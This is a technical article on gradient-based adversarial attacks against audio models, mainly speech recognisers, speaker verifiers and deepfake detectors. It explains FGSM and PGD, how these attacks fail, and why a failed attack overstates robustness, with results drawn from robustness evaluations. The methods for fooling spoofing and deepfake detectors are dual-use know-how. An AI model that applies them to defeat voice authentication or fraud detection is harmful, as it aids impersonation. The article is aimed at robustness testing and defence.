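# Limits of FGSM and PGD: Local Optima, Bounded Search Regions and Adversarial Audio

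## What a gradient attack on audio computes and the three ways it can fail

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered by a small amount to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. For an audio model, the input is a recording, and the wrong output may be a false transcript or the name of the wrong speaker. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are standard ways to compute these alterations. Both follow the gradient of the model's loss and keep the altered recording within a fixed region around the original. Researchers developed them on images and later applied them to audio, where testers use them to measure how robust a model is.

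### The search problem

A digital recording is a list of numbers. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, a three-second clip is a vector x of 48,000 numbers, each between −1 and 1. A trained model f, with its parameters fixed, turns x into an output f(x). A loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly that output fits the correct answer y. It is low when the model gives y a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls.

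An attack keeps the model's parameters fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. ∇ₓL has one entry per audio sample, which is the rate at which the loss would change if only that sample changed slightly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced FGSM, points out that backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient efficiently. The attacker needs white-box access, meaning the ability to read the model's parameters and compute its gradients.

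The signal that the attacker adds to x is the perturbation, δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attack as a constrained maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S

S is the search region, the set of perturbations the attack may use. It is usually an L∞ ball of radius ε, called the budget, which contains every δ that changes no sample by more than ε. At ε = 0.001, each sample may change by up to a thousandth of full scale, so the region for the three-second clip is a box 0.002 wide in each of 48,000 dimensions.

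This version is untargeted, because any wrong output will do. A targeted attack must produce one chosen output t, and the sign of the problem changes:

minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over all δ in S

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses the same two formulas, so the statement of the problem has hardly changed in nine years.

Both versions use the loss as a proxy for the measure the tester cares about, which for a speech recogniser is usually the word error rate. This is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so insertions can push it above 100%. A higher loss tends to bring more errors but doesn't guarantee them.

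### The update rules

FGSM takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The sign function reduces each nonzero gradient entry to +1 or −1, so every sample with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the step becomes −ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t)). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives this form and stresses that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

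Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a smaller size α. Starting from δ₀ = 0, iterated FGSM computes

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δₖ), y)))

where k counts the steps and clip cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. The gain over FGSM comes from x + δₖ inside the gradient: the attack measures the slope afresh at each new point. A targeted attack again swaps y for t and the plus sign for a minus.

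PGD is the general form:

δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x + δₖ), y)))

Π denotes projection, which replaces a point outside the search region with the nearest point inside it. In an L∞ ball, the limit on one sample does not depend on the others, so projection just clips each sample to its own limit. For this reason, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks...*, treat iterated FGSM and L∞ PGD as one algorithm. Attacks called PGD often also start from a random point, and sometimes use restarts, running again from other starting points and keeping the best result.

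Audio needs a second clip, because x + δ must remain a valid waveform between −1 and 1. One step on three samples, with ε = 0.010 and α = 0.004, shows both:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original x | 0.200 | −0.500 | 0.995 |
| Current δ | 0.008 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Gradient at x + δ | 0.70 | −0.02 | 1.50 |
| δ after the step | 0.012 | −0.007 | 0.008 |
| δ after clipping to ±0.010 | 0.010 | −0.007 | 0.008 |
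| x + δ | 0.210 | −0.507 | 1.003 |
| x + δ after clipping to ±1 | 0.210 | −0.507 | 1.000 |
| New δ | 0.010 | −0.007 | 0.005 |

Sample 1 reaches the budget and sample 3 reaches full scale. The gradient at sample 1 is 35 times as large as the gradient at sample 2, yet both samples take a step of the same size.

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compares PGD with random noise on Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. Whisper's word error rate was 5.25% on clean speech and 5.21% with random noise within ε = 0.001. PGD within the same budget, with 100 steps of size ε/40, raised it to 38.46%. An automatic score of perceived quality was 4.64 for untouched audio, 4.30 for the noise and 4.12 for PGD. The noise and PGD degrade the sound about equally, so the extra errors come from the direction of the perturbation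 and hardly at all from its size.

### Three ways to fail

An attack can end without a usable adversarial example for three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

One way an attack can fail is that the region is empty, meaning that no perturbation within the budget changes the output. Only a larger or differently shaped region can help then, not more steps or a better search. Joshi and colleagues used iterated FGSM to attack a network that identifies speakers. The network was still correct on 88.0% of recordings at ε = 0.0001 but on only 2.2% at ε = 0.001, so ten times the budget was enough for most recordings. These results don't establish whether the smaller region was empty for the 88%, which would take a proof. Such proofs exist for some models. Jung and Szyller distinguish certified robustness, a guarantee that the output stays the same for every δ in the region, from empirical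 robustness, which is measured by running particular attacks.

Another failure is a missed example, where the region contains an adversarial example but the search does not reach it. A gradient describes the loss only near the current point, and a neural network's loss has many peaks across the region. The search may therefore settle on a local optimum, a point better than all those near it but not necessarily the best in the region. It may also run out of steps, or gradient masking may stop it. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing its adversarial examples. A stalled attack is one whose search stops improving even though its region contains an adversarial example.

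At ε = 0.01, the speaker network was still correct on 89.2% of recordings under FGSM, but on 0.0% under iterated FGSM. Both attacks searched the same region, so that region contained an adversarial example for essentially every recording, and FGSM's single step missed about nine in ten of them. PGD can also miss adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues, who make the strongest case for its reliability, concede that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

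In the remaining failure, the search finds an adversarial example that is unusable because people can hear the perturbation or a small change to the signal undoes it. An L∞ ball limits the change to each sample but doesn't account for the masking threshold, the level at each time and frequency below which the original sound should hide an added one. Joshi and colleagues describe ε = 0.1 as "very perceptible", since most samples of a speech recording lie close to zero. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), Liao, Zhang and colleagues used PGD to raise the word error rate of a small Whisper model from 4.75% to 61.06%. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, reduced the error rate on the same adversarial audio to 16.28%, compared with 6.45% for clean speech through that filter. Loudspeakers and rooms weaken perturbations even more. In *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication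 and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), Kamel, Sood and colleagues conclude that perturbations work well when the attacker has full access to the model but often fail when played over the air.

Of the three failures, only an empty region means the model is robust within the budget. A tester who sees only "attack failed" cannot tell which failure occurred.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The true worst-case figure counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the region. An attack tries a tiny fraction of those perturbations. Any adversarial example it finds is real, but it may find none for some inputs that have them. Measured robust accuracy on a given set of test inputs is therefore never below the true figure. Suppose that a model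 classifies 100 recordings correctly without an attack, and that 60 of them have an adversarial example in the region. An attack that succeeds on 25 of the 60 gives a robust accuracy of 75%, but the true figure is 40%.

Unlike the sampling error in ordinary test accuracy, this error runs in one direction, and a weaker attack makes the model look better. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point, that any attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, which is the worst loss in the region averaged over inputs. The paper also shows that such bounds can be very loose. Two published defences for image classifiers had each kept 75% accuracy in their original form of evaluation, but under stronger attacks one fell below 10% and the other to 0%. PGD can leave a gap as well. *Scaling up the randomized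 gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explicitly reports robust accuracies as upper bounds, and on one model of handwritten digits its attack gave a bound more than 22 percentage points lower than PGD's.

The same thing happens with sound. Prescott and colleagues placed a neural audio codec, a learned compressor, in front of Whisper and attacked the pair at ε = 0.005. A common attack, which treats the codec as if it passed the gradient through unchanged, gave a word error rate of about 7%, close to that of clean speech. An attack that approximated the codec's gradient better produced substantially more errors at the same ε, so the first result made the system look more robust than it was.

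*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because it requires showing that no attack succeeds. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) adds that after an attack fails, a stronger one may still find an adversarial example in the ball. Accuracy under the best attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while the share of inputs with a valid certificate for the correct answer is a lower bound.

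A failed attack is still evidence that there are no adversarial examples, to the extent that the attack would probably have found one if it existed. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking whether the attack would have succeeded in that case, which is often easier to answer than whether adversarial examples exist.

### What "strength" can mean

Papers call attacks "strong" in several senses, and an attack can be strong in one sense but weak in another. In the basic sense, the stronger attack causes more errors on the same model and inputs with the same budget ε. This is the sense that matters for robust accuracy, because only better search within the region tightens the bound on it.

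A second sense is survival of noise, filtering or compression. Kurakin and colleagues measured the opposite, the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly after a given transformation. Filtering can reverse the ranking of attacks. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, an attack that puts a short sound before the speech raised the word error rate to 99.52%, compared with 61.06% for PGD. After a low-pass filter, the rates were 7.52% for that attack and 16.28% for PGD.

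Such comparisons need a baseline, because the transformation itself can cause errors. Prescott and colleagues report that MP3 compression cut Whisper's word error rate under PGD from 38.46% to 19.59%, but raised it from 10.06% to 17.51% for another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. Such heavy compression probably caused more errors in wav2vec 2.0 than the attack did.

Strength can also mean transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model it was not computed on. Transfer seems to depend most on how the two models are related. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on public speech recognisers and tested them on versions of those models that had been trained further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The limit on the perturbation scaled with the loudness of each recording and kept the perturbation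 at least 27 decibels below the speech. For a recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.1, this gives ε ≈ 0.0045, and the result may be faintly audible in pauses.

Perturbations can fail to transfer between unrelated models. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that they transferred between two recognisers of similar design, raising word error rates from 2% on clean speech to as much as 19%, but had no effect on Whisper. Joshi and colleagues applied a ready-made perturbation, computed on a different speaker model with a budget of 0.3, to their own networks, which stayed at 99.9% or 100% accuracy.

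Iterated FGSM reduced the same networks' performance to almost nothing at a thirtieth of the budget, so that last result is not evidence of robustness. Uesato and colleagues describe a more extreme case in image classification, where a defended model lost almost no accuracy to transferred examples even though its true accuracy under attack was 0%.

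## What a single gradient step can and cannot find

On the speaker network that Joshi and colleagues attacked, FGSM missed about nine in ten of the adversarial examples that iterated FGSM found within the same budget. FGSM's single step is enough when the loss is close to linear across the search region, but it can even lower the loss when that condition fails.

### When one step is exact

Write g for the gradient at the original recording and L(x + δ) for the loss with the correct answer held fixed. Near the original, the loss is approximately

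L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

with one term per audio sample. Suppose this formula were exact throughout the L∞ ball. Each term depends on one entry of δ, and the ball limits each entry separately, so an attack can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), where it equals ε|gᵢ|. Applying this to every sample gives FGSM, and the predicted gain in loss is

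ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

For one second of speech, with 16,000 samples, a mean absolute gradient entry of 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the predicted gain in loss is 0.16. Each sample contributes only 0.00001 on average, but all the contributions have the same sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses this sum to explain why inputs with many dimensions are vulnerable: the total grows with the number of dimensions, while the largest change to any one input value stays the same. Random noise gains much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If every gradient entry had magnitude 0.01 and each sample moved by ε in a random direction, the loss would typically change by about 0.0013, less than a hundredth of the change from FGSM.

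FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a model that passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that FGSM raised the error rate of such a model from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's loss is curved, so FGSM can be exact without a linear loss. It is exact whenever no gradient entry changes sign within the region, because moving a sample to the edge of its range in the direction of that sign then never lowers the loss.

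### How curvature defeats the step

A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the gradient changes sign. Let the change in loss be f(δ) = δ(0.06 − δ), with ε = 0.1. The slope at δ = 0 is 0.06, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.1, and the linear formula predicts a gain of 0.006. The actual change is 0.1 × (−0.04) = −0.004, which is worse for the attacker than no perturbation. The best point in the region is δ = 0.03, where f is 0.0009. Iterated FGSM with steps of 0.01 reaches it in three steps and stops because the slope there is zero.

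With ε = 0.03, FGSM would have landed exactly on the best point. A larger budget can therefore make FGSM less successful, although it can never make the true worst case milder. This happens because the predicted gain grows in proportion to ε, while the error from curvature grows roughly with ε². In the example, the error is exactly ε². At ε = 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.0006 and the true gain is 0.0005, but at ε = 0.1 the error exceeds the predicted gain.

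Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. These networks are linear in patches, so their slope changes abruptly at the borders between patches rather than smoothly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM example lie in different patches, and that the FGSM direction is significantly less linear than a random one. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples. That conclusion seems too strong for FGSM, since a path can cross many borders without the slope changing much at any of them.

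Gradient alignment is a more direct check. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) defines it as the average cosine between the gradient at the original input and the gradient at a random point in the region. It is 1 if the loss is linear in the region and near 0 if the gradients are almost unrelated.

### One step against a speech recogniser

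Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tested the linear assumption on Mozilla's implementation of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched their target phrase letter for letter. Their loss was the negative log probability that the model gave the target phrase.

They first found an adversarial example with an iterated search. Then they plotted the loss along the straight line from the original recording to that example, and along the FGSM direction for the same distance. Near the original, the loss fell faster along the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off. Along the line to the adversarial example, the loss kept falling to below 10, where the model produced the target phrase. The iterated search succeeded for all ten random target phrases tried on each of 100 recordings.

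FGSM could still make DeepSpeech mistranscribe a phrase, though with more distortion than an iterated search needs. An untargeted attack like this succeeds as soon as one letter changes, but Carlini and Wagner point out that an error such as "sentense" for "sentence" is of little use to an attacker. A targeted attack has to change much more of the output. DeepSpeech outputs a probability for every character 50 times per second, so a two-second clip produces 100 sets of probabilities that must together spell the target.

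Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to two non-linear parts of the recogniser. The first layer converts the waveform into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact description of the spectrum. A recurrent network then processes these features, carrying a state from each time frame to the next and so applying its non-linear operations many times. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing either part, and they call their evidence preliminary. They also give no FGSM success rate over the test set.

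### Does the explanation carry over?

Current recognisers have mostly replaced recurrent layers with transformers, which relate all time frames through attention. This change may not make a single step more effective, as *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* provides evidence that recurrence is not the main obstacle. Xie, Li and colleagues (2020) ran targeted attacks on three audio classifiers, none of them recurrent, and gave FGSM and PGD the same L∞ budget on each. They also stopped PGD after 0.065 seconds, roughly the time for one step.

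| Classifier | Classes | ε | FGSM success | PGD, about one step | PGD, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | 10 | 0.03 | 11.89% | 11.96% | 96.03% |
| Speakers | 109 | 0.03 | 1.65% | 0.96% | 97.47% |
| Environmental sounds | 10 | 0.05 | 14.46% | 10.08% | 91.74% |

An attack that made every class equally likely would hit the target about 10% of the time with ten classes and 0.9% of the time with 109. FGSM did little better than chance. The full PGD run searched the same region and succeeded on more than 90% of recordings, so the extra steps account for nearly all of the difference.

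FGSM fails at targeted attacks on the sound classifier, a convolutional network that reads the waveform directly, so neither MFCCs nor recurrence is necessary for the failure. Both may still make targeted attacks harder in DeepSpeech. I expect one step to fail to produce exact target transcripts on a transformer too, since a transcript requires many correct outputs and classification requires only one, but these experiments do not test that.

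### Spoofing detectors under one step and ten

A spoofing detector classifies speech as genuine or synthetic. Because there are only two possible outputs, any wrong output is the one a targeted attacker wants, so targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) attacked three such detectors in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*: LCNN-big, a convolutional network with 10 million parameters, and two smaller networks, LCNN-small and SENet12, with about half a million each.

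PGD used five random restarts and took ten steps of size ε/10, which together could move an entry no further than FGSM's single step. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech.

| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
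| LCNN-big | 3.9% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 36.5% | 54.4% | 48.5% | 93.1% |
| LCNN-small | 6.2% | 7.6% | 17.4% | 34.7% | 73.6% | 48.4% | 89.8% |
| SENet12 | 6.1% | 7.7% | 13.9% | 24.9% | 62.7% | 51.6% | 87.2% |

At a 50% error rate, the detector's scores are no better than guessing, and above 50% they tend to rank fakes as more genuine than real speech. FGSM at ε = 5 brought all three detectors to about the level of guessing, while PGD reversed their judgements. PGD at ε = 1 also did more damage than FGSM at ε = 5 on every detector. The perturbations PGD found at ε = 1 also lie inside the ε = 5 region, so FGSM missed stronger perturbations well within its limit.

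These budgets are not comparable to waveform budgets such as ε = 0.001, because Liu and colleagues perturbed the logarithm of the power at each time and frequency, then rebuilt a waveform using the original phase. Adding a constant to a log power multiplies the power, so the same ε allows a larger absolute change where the sound is louder.

That may help explain the result of their listening test. Five listeners heard 50 pairs of recordings, one original and one made adversarial with PGD at ε = 5 against LCNN-big, and had to say which matched a reference. They were right 48.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few listeners, the test could easily have missed a slight audible difference.

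### Newer comparisons on deepfake detectors

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025) compares twelve detectors on five datasets. It reports the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake and a random genuine recording in the right order. For the six detectors that read raw audio, the average AUC fell from 0.75 without an attack to 0.35 under FGSM and 0.09 under PGD.

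FGSM also gave a misleading ranking of the detectors. R5 looked the most robust of the six under FGSM, with an AUC of 0.62, but PGD reduced its AUC to 0.05. R1 had a lower AUC under FGSM, 0.53, but the highest of the six under PGD, 0.29.

For the six detectors that read spectrograms, the averages were almost equal, 0.36 under FGSM and 0.35 under PGD, and on two of them PGD did less damage than FGSM. This near-tie deserves little weight, partly because the budgets ran from 0.001 to 0.2 for FGSM but only from 0.003 to 0.06 for PGD. On one dataset, ASVspoof 2024, the paper also lists identical figures for each spectrogram detector under four different attacks, which would be unlikely in separate runs.

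Some newer evaluations omit FGSM. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests three detectors against PGD in an L∞ ball, PGD in an L2 ball (which limits the perturbation's total energy), and another optimisation attack.

Taking more steps does not solve every problem with following the gradient. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how attacks transfer between detectors of synthetic singing. They argue that iterated attacks keep following the dominant direction of the model they were computed on, a direction that unseen detectors handle well. The attacks do find adversarial examples, but these are too specific to that model. Their attack first moves sideways from the dominant direction, which raised the average success rate on unseen detectors by 13%.

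### Models trained only on FGSM examples

FGSM is most misleading on a model that has learned to resist it. Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples for each batch of training data and trains the model to classify them correctly. PGD makes this slow because every step needs another gradient, so researchers have often used FGSM instead.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a failure of FGSM training in which robustness to PGD suddenly drops to zero. They trained image classifiers at ε = 8/255. When FGSM started from zero, the final model classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. When FGSM started from a random point, accuracy under the same attack was 44.01%.

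Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the collapse around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. FGSM training only requires a low loss at the one point where FGSM lands. A model can achieve this by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface so that the step lands on a harmless point, as in the one-dimensional example. In the second case, adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the region, which makes this a case of gradient masking.

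The random start seems to help mainly by shortening the perturbation. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion dropped the randomness and cut the step from 8/255 to 7/255, accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start. The random start does not protect at larger budgets either. At ε = 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Both results fit an error that grows faster than the budget.

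Researchers still disagree about why training drifts into this state. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared model weights from just before and after the collapse. Moving between them changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% of the robustness, so minimising the loss does little to move the weights back. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, instead liken the collapse to a backdoor, in which the model learns to recognise the FGSM perturbation as a trigger.

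A few extra steps may not expose the problem. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model. These experiments all used images, so they don't show how often audio models collapse. But the mechanism requires only a loss that can curve inside the region, so an audio defence trained on FGSM examples should be tested using PGD with many steps.

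### When one step is still useful

FGSM can still be useful for training. Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and used exact verification to prove what share of inputs were robust at ε = 0.1. The share was 96.8% after FGSM training with a random start and 96.7% after PGD training. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods on images. One of the best single-step methods reached 50.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, after 2,937 seconds of training. The best PGD training reached 50.49% in 7,027 seconds. Pan and Yao chose every final model by its accuracy under ten-step PGD, so even the single-step methods relied on a stronger attack to detect a collapse.

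In testing, FGSM gives a good estimate when the loss is nearly linear within the budget. Before the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. A tester can check gradient alignment on the actual model and budget before relying on the estimate. A small ε alone does not guarantee that the estimate is good. At the smallest budget in the spoofing experiments, PGD produced more than twice the error rate of FGSM on LCNN-small.

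FGSM also works as a first pass in an untargeted test, so that the slower PGD attack only has to run on the recordings where FGSM fails. Xie and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per recording for FGSM and between 1.36 and 4.33 seconds for PGD. The time saved depends on how many recordings FGSM succeeds on.

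## How often PGD gets stuck in a poor local optimum

PGD handles much of the curvature that makes FGSM fail, but each step still follows the local direction that increases the loss, so it can get stuck at a local maximum where the model's answer is still correct. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD with an exact search on small image networks. Its figures imply that PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the vulnerable inputs, meaning inputs that a network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example in the search region.

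### Basins of attraction

Suppose a perturbation δ has a single entry and a budget of ε = 0.01. The loss has a low peak of 1 at δ = −0.004 and a high peak of 3 at δ = 0.008, with a valley between them at δ = 0.006. The model makes mistakes only where the loss exceeds 2, so all the adversarial examples lie around the high peak.

With small steps, PGD climbs to the low peak if it starts left of the valley and to the high peak if it starts right of it. The set of starting points that lead to a peak is called that peak's basin of attraction. The high peak's basin runs from 0.006 to 0.01, which is a fifth of the region. A run that starts at the original recording (δ = 0) always ends at the low peak, however many steps it takes. Larger steps could carry the search across the valley, so the basins depend on the step size as well as the loss.

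The high peak is three times as high as the low one but its basin is only a quarter as wide, so a higher peak doesn't always have a wider basin.

### What restarts can do

Let p be the chance that a random start lands in the basin of some adversarial example. If the starts are independent, R restarts all miss with probability (1 − p)^R.

| p | Restarts | Chance that all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% |
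| 0.2 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 20 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 5% |

The formula also gives an approximate upper limit on p when every restart fails. After R failures, p is probably below about 3/R, because a larger p would have produced a success at least 95% of the time. After a thousand failures, p could still be as high as about 0.3%, and no number of failures shows that p is zero.

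A success rate that has stopped rising is weak evidence too, because p differs between inputs. If half of the vulnerable recordings in a test set have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.001, ten restarts find adversarial examples for 50.4% of them and twenty restarts for 51.0%. The success rate barely rises, even though the attack still misses nearly half of the vulnerable recordings.

In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of attention in image transformers, then repeated their PGD attacks with three random starts per image. Success rates rose on all four datasets. Some rise was to be expected, since the original figures were averages over separate runs. The comparison between the two kinds of attention still had the same result. Three restarts may be enough to compare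 similar models, but they are weak evidence of how many adversarial examples remain.

### A hundred thousand restarts per image

The best evidence in PGD's favour comes from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They took five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and five from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They started PGD from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both normally and adversarially trained networks.

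For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points, which shows that the runs had reached separate peaks. Two end points were also typically about as far apart as two random points in the ball, with an angle of nearly 90° between them, but distance alone is weak evidence of separate peaks because a pixel that has no effect on the output keeps its random starting value. The region therefore contains many peaks of nearly the same height, and the final loss depends little on which one PGD reaches.

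From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find a much higher loss than PGD does. If they are right, a model that resists PGD also resists all such attacks. In one of their tests, which fits the conjecture, a digit classifier trained against PGD kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 94.0% under 40 steps with a different loss.

Madry et al. concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist, but argue that gradient methods would struggle to find them. They compare this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. That standard is reasonable for someone worried about gradient-based attackers, but it doesn't help a tester who wants to know the true robust accuracy, which also depends on the adversarial examples PGD can't find.

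The experiment shows that further restarts would be almost pointless on those ten images. None of the 100,000 runs was an outlier, so starting points that lead to a much higher loss probably fill less than 0.003% of each region. However, this doesn't prove that PGD found the highest possible loss. If the high peak in the one-dimensional example had a narrow enough basin, every run would miss it and end at a loss of exactly 1.

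Ten images are also too few to reveal an occasional failure. If PGD missed an adversarial example on 3% of images, a random sample of ten would contain no such image 74% of the time.

Judging by the digit classifier's accuracy, small differences in loss can matter. Without an attack, it classified 98.8% of images correctly. One 40-step run per image reduced this to 93.2%, and 20 restarts reduced it to 90.4%. The single run therefore fooled the classifier on 5.6 of every 100 images and the 20 restarts on 8.4, so a single run found only two-thirds of the vulnerable images that 20 runs found. An image counts as vulnerable if an attack changes the model's answer, and when two runs end at nearly the same loss, one can change the answer while the other doesn't.

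### What exact search found

Tjeng and colleagues replaced PGD's gradient ascent with a search whose answer can be proven correct. Their method works on networks built from piecewise-linear parts such as ReLU units. It first computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input z to each ReLU unit across the search region. If l ≥ 0, the unit always passes its input through, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In both cases, the unit is linear across the region.

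The remaining units can switch between the two states. Each of these gets a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Four constraints then describe the unit's output h exactly:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. Once every a is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine whether any δ in the region produces a wrong answer.

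Trying every combination would take far too long, so the solver fixes the variables one at a time and first solves an easier problem in which the others may take fractional values. If this problem has no solution, no combination with those fixed values can contain an adversarial example, and the solver discards them all. The solver stops when it finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists, or reaches the time limit of 1,200 seconds per input.

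The search gave a definite answer for every MNIST test image in five combinations of network and budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The first four rows show convolutional networks with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last row shows a fully connected network trained against PGD. The final column is calculated from the other three error rates.

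| Training | ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

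At ε = 0.1, PGD misses about one vulnerable image in nine, but its error rate is still nearly right because most images are not vulnerable at that ε. At ε = 0.4, PGD underestimates the error rate by almost ten percentage points.

The exact search also found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, as it should. PGD missed at least 15% of the vulnerable images on one CIFAR-10 network and at least 18% on another. These figures are minimums because the exact search reached its time limit on a few images.

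### Why PGD misses examples near the edge

Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD missed. For each vulnerable digit, they computed the minimum distortion, the smallest L∞ budget at which an adversarial example exists. They grouped the digits by this value and ran PGD once on each from a random starting point. PGD's success rate was very high when the minimum distortion was small, but dropped sharply as the distortion approached ε.

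They attribute this to the size of the basins. When the nearest adversarial example is close to the original, adversarial examples tend to fill more of the region, so more starting points lead to one. When it is almost ε away, all of them lie near the region's edge.

In a linear approximation, the attack has less room for error the closer an image's minimum distortion is to ε. Suppose that every entry of δ ends at +ε or −ε, and that the attack has its full effect when every entry has the right sign. If the entries with the wrong sign account for a share w of the total absolute gradient, the effect shrinks to 1 − 2w of its full size. An image with a minimum distortion of 0.5ε requires half the full effect, so the attack succeeds as long as w is at most 25%. At 0.98ε, w can be at most 1%.

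If the loss were linear, PGD would get every sign right from any starting point. In a real network, the best sign for one entry depends on the others, so PGD ends at peaks where the loss is high but not the highest possible. This is enough for most vulnerable images, but not for those that are only just vulnerable. The exact results are therefore compatible with those of Mądry and colleagues, because PGD can reach almost the same loss every time and still miss an adversarial example if an error requires a slightly higher loss.

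Distance from the edge doesn't fully explain how often PGD succeeds. At the same minimum distortion, PGD succeeded less often on the networks trained for larger budgets. Those networks also had larger search regions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training and region size.

### Adversarial examples planted to evade PGD

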